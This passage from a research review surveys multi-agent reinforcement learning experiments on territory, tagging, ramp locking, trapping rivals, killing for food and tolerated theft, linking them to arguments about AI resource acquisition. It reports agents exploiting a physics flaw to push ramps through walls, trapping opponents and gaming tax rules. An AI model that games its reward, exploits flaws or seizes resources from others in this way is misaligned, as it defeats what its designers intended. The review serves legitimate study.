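| Walled regions, one with denser apples | One | Higher | Yes |
| Walled regions, equal apples | Three | Lower | No early advantage |
| No interior walls | Open on all sides | Lower | No early advantage |

An agent could guard a region alone if it had only one entrance, and the first agent to learn this took most of the reward for a long time. Learning early brought no such advantage when regions had three entrances or no walls. The number and arrangement of apples were the same on the three maps with equal regions, so the difference came from how easily agents could keep others out.

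The lead was permanent only on the map where one defensible region had denser apples than the others. Apples regrow faster when more of them are nearby, so this region also produced more, and an agent that held it had a better supply to defend. On the map with equal regions, other agents could do as well once they learned to defend an entrance.

People have also divided common resources into territories. Perolat and colleagues compare their results with lobster fisheries and with a similar laboratory game in which human players often divided up the ground. People can bargain, build consensus and appeal to local officials, while these agents could only move and use the beam. The similarity suggests that trial and error alone can produce territories, but it does not show that the agents formed them the way people do.

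### Why every agent ends up tagging

Perolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, to work out what each agent gains by tagging. The diagram plots a player's average reward from each of two options against the number of other players who choose one of them. As in the Gathering study, the options were whole policies, and in this case one policy tagged and the other did not. The researchers combined taggers and non-taggers in different proportions and recorded the rewards each type received.

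After 3,000 episodes of training, a tagger earned more than a non-tagger in every mixture. Tagging was the better choice whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve agents to tag. The average reward across the group was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers, but any of those non-taggers would have gained by switching to tagging.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, both players do better if neither defects, but in the commons game the group did better with some taggers than with none. A few taggers limited the harvesting pressure on the apples, while too many removed agents that could have been harvesting. In the mixture that was best for the group, the five taggers earned more than the seven non-taggers.

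The incentives had been different earlier in training. After 500 episodes, replacing one tagger with a non-tagger lowered the rewards of all the other agents, whether or not they tagged. By 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents were non-taggers, each further replacement raised the rewards of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers. The rules of the environment stayed the same, so this change came from the agents' learning.

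The non-taggers in the diagram were agents that could not tag, so it doesn't show how agents with that ability would fare if they agreed not to use it. It also represents each policy as a fixed choice, although real learners keep adjusting to one another.

### Later tests of rooms and open fields

The most extensive later use of the commons game is in Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent worlds for testing how trained agents cope with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced three versions of the game, called Commons Harvest: one with an open field, one with rooms that a single agent can defend, and one with rooms that have two entrances.

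Agents again excluded rivals from rooms that one agent could defend. Agents that got inside learned to shoot invaders as they came down the corridor and harvested sustainably because they could count on the future apples. The researchers describe this result as reliable, but it is not fully independent confirmation because their team overlaps with that of the 2017 study and partly relies on its findings.

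Agents learned to keep rivals out when they could do it alone, but rooms with two entrances were much harder. Two agents had to guard one door each and trust each other not to overharvest, and Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found it difficult to get the best available agents to learn this. To create reliable partners for their tests, they penalised agents during training for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each agent then treated its half as a separate room, and harvesting became sustainable again.

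In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the collection and treated exclusion as the best known solution in the rooms with one entrance. They note that agents could in principle harvest just as much, with less inequality, by taking turns in the room, but they had never seen agents learn this spontaneously. Their main score would not reward the greater equality, because it is the average harvest of the tested agents.

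In the open field, the apples collapsed in the later experiments as they had in 2017, but tagging did not lead to a recovery. Agapiou and colleagues report that self-interested agents trained there did not harvest sustainably, even though they had a beam and trained for a billion steps. One possible reason is that apples regrow more slowly in Melting Pot. The chance of regrowth per step is at most 0.025, against 0.1 in the original, and with a single apple nearby it is 0.001 instead of 0.01. An overharvested patch therefore recovers much more slowly when the population falls. The learning methods and the number of agents also differ, so the comparison cannot identify the cause, but the protective effect of fighting may depend on fast enough regrowth.

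In two Melting Pot tests, however, denial is the recommended way to protect the field. Five agents share it with two strangers that overharvest, and the five are meant to limit their own harvesting and shoot the strangers whenever they come too close to a patch. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a new training method scored an average of 1.63 on this version of the game, where 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a selfish agent trained for a billion steps. The score counts only apples, so it doesn't show how much of the result came from restraint and how much from driving the strangers away.

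More recent work on the game has focused on preventing collapse. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, put two agents on a small grid with one tree of 16 apples. They found that combining individual and collective rewards led to fewer collapses. They measured the group's consumption, the apples remaining, inequality, and how long agents waited between meals, but none of these directly shows whether one agent kept the other from the tree.

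### When territory itself earns reward

Melting Pot's Territory games address a different question because they reward agents directly for holding territory, much as the commons game rewards picking apples. Each player paints walls in its own colour. In the 2022 version, the paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then gives its owner a reward at random times, on average once every hundred steps.

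Attacking a neighbour gives no direct reward but can be very valuable, because two hits remove a player for the rest of the episode and free all its walls for others to claim. Two hits on a wall destroy it permanently. In one version, every player starts in its own room, which makes a peaceful division easy. Agapiou and colleagues warn that a single invasion can still spread conflict, because a player that leaves to attack its neighbour leaves its own room undefended.

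These rules did not always produce aggressive agents. To obtain very aggressive opponents for their tests, Agapiou and colleagues trained them alongside agents that received extra reward for shooting. The opponents received no such bonus themselves, but became aggressive because they trained with agents that did. The collection also includes agents that claim a moderate area and mostly tolerate their neighbours. Agents thus behaved quite differently under rules that combined permanent removal with an incentive to expand, which is evidence that the rules alone do not explain the aggression.

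### Exclusion without a weapon

An agent can also exclude a rival by always getting to the resource first. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained groups of two to ten independent learners to compete repeatedly for one prize. The agents could not attack each other. An agent that reaches the prize alone gets 100 points. If some but not all of the agents arrive together, each gets a reduced share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything.

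With two agents, one ended up monopolizing the prize. This can last because, if one agent always goes for the prize, the other gets nothing whether it goes too or stays away, so it has no incentive to compete. The loser could break the monopoly by repeatedly going for the prize, leaving the winner with nothing until it gave way, but a learner guided by its own immediate rewards has little reason to discover this.

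With three or more agents, no one held a monopoly, but the agents did not learn to take turns either. On one of the measures that Papadopoulos and colleagues used, they were 7–35% worse at taking turns than agents acting at random. Their total rewards were still almost equal, with a fairness score above 0.92 out of 1, because the totals did not reflect how long some agents waited between wins. The equality measure in the commons game has the same weakness, because it compares how many apples each agent collects over a whole episode. A group in which agents keep each other out for long, irregular stretches can score as well as one that takes regular turns.

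## Locking ramps and boxes in hide-and-seek

In the commons game, agents drove rivals away from apples and then ate the apples themselves. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents instead learned to lock ramps and boxes that they had no use for, so that the other team could not use them. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019) ran the experiment in a simulated arena where agents can push and climb solid objects, which also block movement and sight.

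### The rules

One team hides and the other seeks, with one to three agents on each side. The arena holds three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated, and two movable ramps. Agents can't move the walls, but the layout of walls and rooms changes between episodes. An agent can move, grab the nearest object and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

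An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move and no agent scores. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets +1 if no seeker can see any hider and −1 otherwise, while every seeker gets the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square gets −10. Agents get no reward for touching, moving or locking objects.

Baker and colleagues trained the agents by self-play. One policy network controlled every agent on both teams, though each agent acted on its own observations and memory. The same network therefore learned to lock ramps as a hider and to climb them as a seeker. Agents with separate networks went through the same stages but needed more experience.

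### Six stages

| Stage | Episodes of training | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 2. Forts | About 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and hide inside |
| 3. Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| 4. Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building |
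| 5. Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the fort and jump in |
| 6. Surf defence | Later still | Hiders lock all the boxes they don't need before building |

Hiders locked objects for two reasons. In stage 2 they locked the walls of their own fort to protect it. In stages 4 and 6 they locked objects they had no use for, to deny them to the seekers.

Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage, but seekers can still climb a locked ramp, even though they can't move it. Seekers learned to bring a box to the locked ramp, step from the ramp onto the box, and ride it across the arena. This worked because the simulation lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it has grabbed moves with it.

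Locking the boxes helped the hiders, but their average reward kept falling after they learned to do it. Baker and colleagues thought this was probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. During the preparation phase, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

### Why locking pays

The game is zero-sum between the teams, apart from the penalty for leaving the area. In an invented example, the hiders finish a fort in the preparation phase, and a seeker then needs 60 steps to fetch a ramp and jump in. Each hider scores +1 for 60 steps and −1 for the remaining 84, a total of −24. If the hiders had locked the ramps out of reach, each would have scored +144. Locking the ramps therefore raises each hider's score by 168 and lowers each seeker's by the same amount. A hider gains from locking a ramp whenever a seeker would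 otherwise have used it, even though the hider will never climb it.

Hiders also give up little by locking. An agent in Gathering gave up apples while it aimed, but hiders do most of their locking when nobody can score and the seekers cannot interfere, so they lose only time that they could have spent on the fort. The reward comes much later, so the discount factor matters. Baker and colleagues set it at 0.998, which makes staying hidden for all 144 scoring steps worth about 103 points from the first step of an episode. At 0.99, the default in Gathering, it would be worth about 29.

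The rule that seekers cannot unlock a ramp locked by hiders also matters, because otherwise locking would delay them only briefly. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler world, the quadrant environment, where agents could lock boxes but not ramps. It has two boxes, one ramp and a single corner room with one or two doors. The hiders pulled the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors with the boxes. In the main game, some hiders also learned to remove a ramp from the game by pushing it into a corner at a certain angle, where a flaw in the physics simulation let it pass through the outer wall.

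The hiders' method depended on what each world allowed, but the seekers always ended up without a ramp. This makes denial seem less likely to be an accident of the locking rule. However, all of these worlds were zero-sum and had a ramp that could defeat a fort.

### How the opponent creates new tasks

An agent training on a fixed task has little left to learn once it has solved that task. In hide-and-seek, the rules stay the same, but each team's task changes as the other team learns. Once the hiders built forts, chasing no longer worked, which gave the seekers a reason to use ramps. The ramps then made the forts unsafe. Baker and colleagues call such a sequence an autocurriculum, a term from earlier work by Leibo and others at DeepMind.

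The hiders began to lock ramps only after seekers learned to use them, because locking a ramp brought no reward before then. Seekers learned to use ramps after the hiders had been building forts for about 75 million episodes, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away within about 10 million more. This order suggests that the hiders learned a response to a particular way of losing, since agents with a general tendency to secure useful objects would probably have started earlier.

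However, agents that learn by trial and error cannot anticipate a threat that has never occurred. A system that could reason about its opponent might realize how the opponent could use a ramp, and so lock it in the first game.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely visited. When novelty depended only on where the boxes were, the boxes moved a great deal. When it depended on everything an agent could observe, including other agents, the boxes moved much less. OpenAI's account of the work describes these agents as moving objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion", whereas the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. The comparison supports the claim that competition produced the building. It provides little evidence about whether agents without rivals would hoard, because a reward for novelty gives an agent no reason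 to keep anything.

Baker and colleagues expected agents not to progress beyond the six stages in this environment, because the arena allows only a limited number of strategies.

### What the sequence depended on

In early versions, the arena had no boundary. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, reports that hiders always won by grabbing a movable wall and running backwards forever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it. Hiders learned to build forts and lock ramps only after they could no longer use this much simpler strategy.

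Baker and colleagues next varied how much the arena changed between episodes:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls and rooms | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
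| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Walls made the largest difference. With random walls and rooms, even one hider against one seeker went through all six stages. Without walls, only the larger teams got as far as locking ramps. In two of the settings that stopped at stage 2, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields. Walls probably matter because a lone hider in an open space must enclose itself on every side, whereas a room already provides most of a fort. Without a fort, ramps are no threat, so hiders have no reason to lock them.

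The researchers kept the batch size, which is the amount of experience averaged over in each update, constant in these runs. They measured it in chunks of ten consecutive steps. Some of the settings that stopped early might have gone further with a larger batch, since batch size had a strong effect in the main game. With the default of 64,000 chunks, agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion steps, in 34 hours. (The account of the stages gives an approximate figure of 110 million episodes.) Halving the batch slowed training but hardly changed the number of episodes required. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, agents did not reach ramp defence within the episode limit, though they might have with longer training.

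The agents also needed information during training that they lacked in play. Alongside the policy, Baker and colleagues trained a value function, a second network that predicts future reward from the current situation. The policy learns by comparing this prediction with what happened. The value function could see every object and agent in the arena, including those hidden from the agent being trained. When the researchers limited it to the agent's own view, agents trained with the same computing budget never progressed beyond ramp use.

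The paper doesn't explain why the agents didn't learn ramp defence in particular. One plausible reason is that a hider locks a ramp at the edge of the arena and then shuts itself in a fort, where it can no longer see the ramp. A value function with the same limited view would be less able to link the locked ramp to the rewards that follow.

Changing the minimum number of elongated boxes, or giving each agent its own lock instead of one shared by the team, could also greatly increase the experience agents needed. Denial in hide-and-seek was therefore hard to learn, and a smaller project might have found none. As with the larger networks in Gathering, only sufficiently capable learners may discover denial, but the researchers varied the amount of training within only one family of games.

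### Forts around food

In the appendix, Baker and colleagues describe three games that add food. These games show more directly than the main game how agents treat a resource, because ramps and boxes have no value of their own.

In one game, five food pellets lie close together near the centre of the arena. Each pellet can give the hiders +1 per step, the same as for staying hidden, and all hiders share the reward. They can eat only after the preparation phase, and only while every hider is out of sight and the food is near and visible. The hiders learned to lock the ramps at the boundary and build their fort around the food. The amount they ate fell as seekers got better at chasing, rose when hiders learned to build forts, levelled off when seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when hiders learned to defend against ramps.

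The hiders fenced off the food with a fort where they could eat unseen. Seekers got nothing from it, so the hiders were not keeping it from a competitor. The game therefore tests whether hiders will move their shelter for a reward, not whether they will monopolise the food.

In another game, the food disappears when a hider eats it, and new food appears elsewhere within a central square. Three hiders have eight elongated boxes and face two seekers in a space with no outer walls. To eat throughout the episode, the hiders need a fort that encloses the whole square.

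| Side of the food square, as a share of the arena's side | Share of the arena's area | What the hiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 2.8% | A fort around the whole square, after about 15 billion samples |
| 1/5 | 4% | A fort around the whole square, after about 45 billion samples |
| 1/4 | 6.25% | A small fort for themselves, ignoring the food |

A modest increase in the size of the square tripled the experience the hiders needed, and a further increase made them give up the food altogether. Baker and colleagues do not say whether eight boxes were too few to enclose the largest square or whether the agents failed to discover how. If there were too few boxes, ignoring the food was sensible. Otherwise, the agents got less reward than they could have. Either way, they pursued the food only when they could learn a practical way to hold it, which is consistent with Bostrom's condition that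 acquiring resources must be worth the effort.

### Trapping the seekers

The last of the three games has no hiding. Fifty food pellets are scattered over a central square whose sides are two-thirds as long as the arena's. Whenever a seeker collects a pellet, each seeker gets +3, and the hiders' reward is the negative of the seekers'. The game is zero-sum, and because the hiders cannot gain anything from the food themselves, their only task is to keep the seekers from eating it.

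An episode lasts 200 steps. Only the hiders can move during the first 100 steps, and they cannot move during the last 60. There are three hiders, two seekers and seven elongated boxes.

Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort covering as much food as possible. Instead, after about 70 billion samples, the hiders learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and wall them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box and closed the trap without blocking the others' way out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes for the wall so that the seekers could not break out.

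Trapping the seekers makes sense given the rules. A fence around the food would have to be about 2.7 times as long as the arena is wide, while a corner already provides two sides of a trap. The trap also has to hold for the last 60 steps without guards, and a small one is easier to secure. Although the researchers described the task as protecting food, the reward depended only on how much the seekers ate, and imprisoning them was the easiest way to reduce that amount.

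The researchers also varied a small penalty for hiders that stood too close to the wall. In the original game, it applied only after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the hiders learned the trap in half as many samples, and one of them stayed inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the episode, learning took twice as long as in the original game. In that version, the hiders stayed in the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. The hiders learned to trap the seekers even when the penalty made this harder, but every version gave them 100 steps to push seekers that could not resist.

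### Did the agents acquire a habit of locking?

Agents that had locked ramps in hundreds of millions of episodes might keep doing so where it no longer served a purpose. To test transfer, Baker and colleagues continued training the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained with the novelty reward.

| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
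|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as agents starting from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |
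| Object counting | Watch boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than agents trained for novelty |

The weak result on shelter construction is surprising because that task is the most like building a fort. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills depended on the game in which they learned them. They also tested policies saved at each of the six stages. On the construction tasks, agents from stage 1, which had not yet learned to use objects, did about as well as agents from later stages. On lock and return, stage 6 agents did 20% better than stage 1 agents, which Baker and colleagues attribute to better memory.

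The agents had only a small advantage on the two locking tests. This is weak evidence against a general habit of locking, because the tests are poorly suited to detecting one. Both tasks reward locking directly (+5 for each box locked correctly), so an agent that locks boxes may have learned to do so from the new reward. The researchers also reset the last layer of the network, which turns its internal signals into actions, before the extra training. This would have at least partly erased any readiness to lock whatever was nearby.

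The researchers also tested the agents in altered versions of hide-and-seek without further training. The hiders' reward fell only gradually when there were three or four ramps instead of two. They apparently coped with more ramps than they had trained with, although the researchers measured reward and not how many ramps the hiders locked. Seekers were still present, so the hiders still had a reason to lock the ramps.

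None of these tests measured denial without an opponent. Measuring it would require putting trained hiders, with their networks unchanged, into an arena without seekers and counting the ramps and boxes they lock.

### Reproductions and later versions

Two later projects reproduced the stages up to ramp defence with different training systems. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, rebuilt large-scale training for the full environment and reached the same solution as OpenAI up to five times faster. They report four stages, the last of which is ramp locking. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, used the quadrant environment. Their method restarts games from situations where agents are likely to learn the most, instead of always starting from the beginning. All four stages appeared with half as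 much experience as ordinary self-play needed.

These results make it unlikely that ramp defence was a quirk of OpenAI's software, though they aren't fully independent, because Yi Wu, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, worked on both. *AutoDIME* (2022) used a slightly modified quadrant environment in which an automatic "teacher" chose where the boxes and ramps started, and hiders again dragged the ramps inside their barricades.

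*Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) took two tasks from hide-and-seek. In one, a single seeker learns to use a ramp against a hider that cannot move. In the other, cooperating agents earn reward for locking all the boxes. Neither task involves competition over the objects. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) trained hiders through four difficulty levels designed by the researchers, so competition did not produce its sequence of tasks.

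Simulating the game now takes much less computing time than it did in 2019. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) reports a version that runs more than 1.9 million steps per second on one graphics chip. At that speed, the 31.7 billion steps that led to ramp defence would take under five hours, excluding the time to train the networks. Computing time is therefore a weak reason for not running the test without seekers.

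The most recent version replaces trained networks with a language model. In *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), one hider played against one seeker, both based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The hider arranged the scene before the seeker took its turn. The agents saw only rendered images and acted by writing short programs. After each round of five games, each side wrote down lessons for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4, and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10.

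Chi and colleagues warn against comparing these rounds directly with the millions of episodes in 2019, because the language model had already learned about objects and tools. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment, which would make the same strategies less of a discovery. They report that agents built shelters and used ramps, but that no hider locked or removed a ramp. The hiders may have needed more rounds to find a defence. They also never saw the seeker's observations, which could have made it hard to work out how the seeker had got in.

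## Killing, blocking, stockpiling and theft in other simulated worlds

The gathering game in MAgent rewards each agent for the food it eats, as DeepMind's Gathering does, whereas hide-and-seek scores two teams against each other. MAgent is a platform for grid worlds with up to a million agents. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2017) report that trained agents first rushed to the food, but when two of them came close, they tried to kill each other.

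### Killing for food

Zheng and colleagues do not list the rewards. The developers of the original code, geek-ai's *MAgent*, now direct users to a newer version, and Farama Foundation's *Gather* gives its default settings:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eating a piece of food | +5 |
| Each hit on a piece of food (it takes five) | +0.5 |
| Any attack | −0.1 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Each time step | −0.01 |

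Killing earns nothing under these rules, and the attack costs 0.1. The 2017 agents may have trained with other values.

The penalty is too small to discourage many attacks. If the rewards add up, a piece of food is worth 7 points: 5 for eating it and 0.4 for each of the five hits. Attacking a neighbour loses the agent 0.1 points, plus about 0.07 if it delays a meal by one step at a discount factor of 0.99. Killing is therefore worthwhile if it brings the killer even a fortieth of an extra piece of food.

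Agents also have a reason to kill in self-defence, as they did in Gathering, because one hit kills and a dead agent loses a point and all the food it would have eaten later. Zheng and colleagues describe the killing as a way to monopolise food, but their demonstration cannot separate that motive from self-defence. They also report no runs with more or less food, so their results, unlike those from Gathering, do not show how scarcity affects aggression. The Farama Foundation expects agents to leave each other alone until food runs short, but offers no measurements.

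Killing is also easy to discover here. In the current version, agents eat by attacking food, so they practise the attack from the beginning and sometimes hit a neighbour by chance. In Gathering, by contrast, the beam was useful only against the other agent.

MAgent's agents share one network, so each of them fights copies of itself. They still fight because the network is trained on each agent's own reward. Attackers' gains train the network how to act when a rival is within reach, and victims' losses train it how to respond when a rival comes near.

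In Pursuit, another game on the platform, predators earn reward for attacking prey. Although they get no reward for trapping prey, they learned to surround an animal and hold it there, which let them attack it repeatedly while it was alive and collect reward at every step.

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) used a simpler reward in a world modelled on online role-playing games. An agent gets 1 point for each step it stays alive. It starts with 32 units of food and 32 of water and uses one of each per step. The agent loses health when either runs out, and dies when its health reaches zero. Without eating or drinking, it lives for about 37 steps.

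Water never runs out, but food does. A forest tile gives 5 units of food and then has a 2.5% chance per step of growing back, which takes 40 steps on average. Each agent that eats one unit per step therefore needs at least eight forest tiles to live indefinitely.

Agents can attack each other, and each point of damage moves one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. A close-range blow does 10 damage, enough to kill an agent at full health, so it can remove a competitor and bring the attacker as much food as two forest tiles. Suarez and colleagues added the transfer as an incentive to fight. The reward function has no term for violence, but attackers gain food and water, so the fact that agents learn to attack here is weak evidence that conflict arises without encouragement.

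The best-known result from this world is that agents spread out to avoid one another. As the number of agents grew, they explored more of the map, and when Suarez and colleagues trained several populations with separate networks, each tended to settle in its own region. However, the agents could not take food by force, because the software ignored attacks in the foraging experiments. Suarez and colleagues also note that clear separation depends on making encounters unfavourable.

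With combat enabled, agents learned to choose between attack styles and to strike from the edge of their range, while the software picked the target with the lowest health. In tournaments with combat, populations trained with it easily beat those trained only to forage. Suarez and colleagues do not report how much of the agents' food came from attacks, so it is unclear whether they lived mainly by raiding or foraging.

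Agents in later versions of the environment have other ways to get supplies. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version in which 128 agents can forage, fight, improve their skills, and buy and sell items on a global market.

### Walls of workers and walls of houses

An agent can also deny others a resource by standing in the way. In Lux, a game from a contest on the machine-learning site Kaggle, two teams gather fuel and build cities on a grid. Each cycle has 30 turns of day and 10 of night, when cities and workers must burn fuel or disappear. The team with more city tiles after 360 turns wins. Workers cannot enter a square that holds an enemy worker or city tile, so a team can use either to block its opponent.

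Chen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition*, trained a single network to control all of a team's units, in three phases:

1. The team earned reward for gaining workers, city tiles, research points and fuel.
2. It earned reward only at the end of the game. The winner received the square root of its lead in city tiles, and the loser received the negative of that number.
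3. The winner received +1 and the loser −1.

Workers learned to stand in a diagonal row and move forwards and backwards together, which expanded their team's territory and limited the enemy's movement. When one died, another nearby took its place. Workers move only north, south, east or west, so an enemy cannot slip between two that touch at a corner. Five workers in a diagonal can close off a corner of the map containing ten other squares. The teams also built long rows of city tiles that kept enemies out.

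Chen and colleagues counted how often five or more workers formed a diagonal, and the number generally rose during training. This rise is better evidence of a learned tactic than a few striking recordings. Their system also won up to 90% of its games against the policy that won the Kaggle contest.

No phase rewarded walls directly, but the last two were zero-sum, so a team still benefited from holding the enemy back. Because one network controlled every worker on a team, the row is one player's tactic against another. It is only weak evidence about whether separate agents with their own goals would keep each other out.

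OpenAI's system for the two-team video game Dota 2 provides even weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues list it among systems whose designers used knowledge of the game to write rewards for each agent by hand. Players use "denying" to mean killing their own weak units before the enemy can earn gold from them. An agent that learns to do this may be responding to a hand-written reward for it. Even without such a reward, one team must lose, so an agent can help its own team win by keeping gold from the enemy.

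The AI Economist, a simulated economy built at the software company Salesforce, offers a fairer test. Agents gather wood and stone, trade them on an open market, and build houses. Other agents can't walk through these houses, so an agent could use them to fence off a forest or quarry.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, rewarded each agent for the change in its own utility at every step. Utility rises with the coins it holds and falls with the labour it has done:

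$$u = \frac{z^{1-\eta} - 1}{1-\eta} - l$$

Here *z* is the number of coins, *l* is the total labour, and η is a positive number that sets how quickly extra coins lose value. Moving, gathering, trading and building all add to *l*. The formula does not depend on what other agents have.

The AI agents specialised and did not block one another. The least skilled agents gathered materials and sold them, and the most skilled agent bought materials and built houses. Human players in a version of the same world did block others from areas with resources, and sometimes trapped them in corners.

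Skill differences help to explain why the agents traded. A house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns the least skilled agent 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. If the least skilled agent sells the materials for one house to the most skilled for 15 coins, it earns 3.7 coins more than by building and avoids the labour. The buyer then builds the house and makes 7.2 coins, not counting its labour. Fencing in the seller would deprive the builder of a supplier. Zheng, Trott and colleagues similarly suggest that the agents could profit from trade and should not waste time building houses as barriers.

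Under two of the tax systems, the agents learned an indirect strategy of alternating between high and low incomes, which reduced their total tax. This makes it less likely that they failed to block merely because blocking was too hard to discover.

The comparison with people has a large flaw, however, because they played under different rules from the AI agents. Zheng, Trott and colleagues removed trading from the human version because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough. They also made walking and gathering require no labour, and raised the labour needed to build a house from 10 to 15. The extra labour should have discouraged blocking, but removing the market may have encouraged it, since rivals could no longer supply each other. Training the AI agents without a market would show whether trade kept them from blocking.

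### Exchange, interference and tolerated theft

In the AI Economist, a built-in market carries out the trades. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023), four agents had no market or weapons and could only move, wait, pick up food, and put down half a unit of fruit or greens.

Fruit grows on one side of the map and greens on the other. At each step, an agent eats 0.1 units of each food it carries. It earns 1 point if it eats both foods but only 0.1 if it eats one. It also earns a point for each newly grown unit it picks up. At night, it loses up to 10 points per step in the dark, so agents gather around a small campfire in the centre. Each agent has its own network and its own reward.

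For about 45,000 rounds of training, the agents foraged by day and waited at the fire by night without trading. Then they began to trade, and the practice spread. Two partners stood one square apart, and each put down half a unit of food. If both did, they swapped squares and picked up each other's food. By the end, the four agents exchanged about nine units of fruit and nine of greens over three nights. Each pair traded roughly 1.5 units of each food per night, close to the practical maximum given what agents ate on the walk back.

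An agent that gives up half a unit loses five steps of eating one food, worth 0.5 points. The half unit it receives allows five steps of eating both foods, worth 5 points. The exchange therefore gains the agent about 4.5 points, before discounting.

Garbus and Pollack tested the protection against cheating by taking control of one agent at a time. They tried to grab a partner's food without offering any, and to take back their own offer after the partner had put food down. Every partner they tested withdrew its food in time. But when they acted as outsiders, they stole at least once from seven of the eight pairs.

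In one of the five main runs, one agent collected both foods by itself, so the agents did not form two pairs. Two others, which Garbus and Pollack call Blue and Orange, shared a patch of fruit, while Pink had a patch of greens to itself. Pink regularly left some greens on the ground, and while Orange went to collect them, Pink and Blue traded undisturbed.

When a human took control of Pink and left nothing for Orange, Orange moved into the squares where Pink and Blue were trying to trade and stepped onto a piece of fruit that Blue had put down for Pink. Anthropologists call it "tolerated theft" when people let others take food because defending it would do them more harm than losing it. Here, by leaving nothing for Orange, Pink lost the chance to trade.

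Orange's interference is a form of denial that arose without a specific reward for it and without weapons. An agent that stands near traders will sometimes pick up food they have dropped, and an agent that finds a gift elsewhere will go there instead. Both habits raise its reward, and together they make the gift worthwhile for Pink, so Orange need not have planned to extort food. The test shows that Orange's behaviour depended on the gift, though it covers only one group of trained agents.

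The pattern appeared in one of five runs in the main setting, and in one of five and two of five runs in the two variants where one food was more plentiful, for a total of four runs out of fifteen. Such frequencies are rarely reported.

Exchange depended on the penalty for darkness, just as aggression in Gathering depended on that game's rules. When Garbus and Pollack cut the maximum penalty from 10 points to 3, agents stayed out after dark to collect both foods, exchanged less and earned less in total. With no penalty, some agents gave food away but seldom received any in return, and ten days of training did not produce regular trade.

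### Stockpiling

An agent hoards when it takes or holds more of a resource than it uses. Garbus and Pollack's Trading Game allowed hoarding because it set no limit on what an agent could carry. Agents with more food than they could eat sometimes dropped the surplus. Neither keeping nor dropping it brought extra reward, so they had no reason to prefer either. The game rewarded agents for picking up new food, so an agent that gathered too much would still have earned a direct reward.

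In the AI Economist, an agent gains utility simply from holding coins, so accumulating them is a goal in itself. The utility formula also limits accumulation. If η were 0.5, for example, the hundredth coin would add about a twentieth as much utility as the first but take the same labour to earn. An agent eventually does better by stopping. Bostrom's argument for endless acquisition assumes that gathering more takes less and less effort, which these rules exclude.

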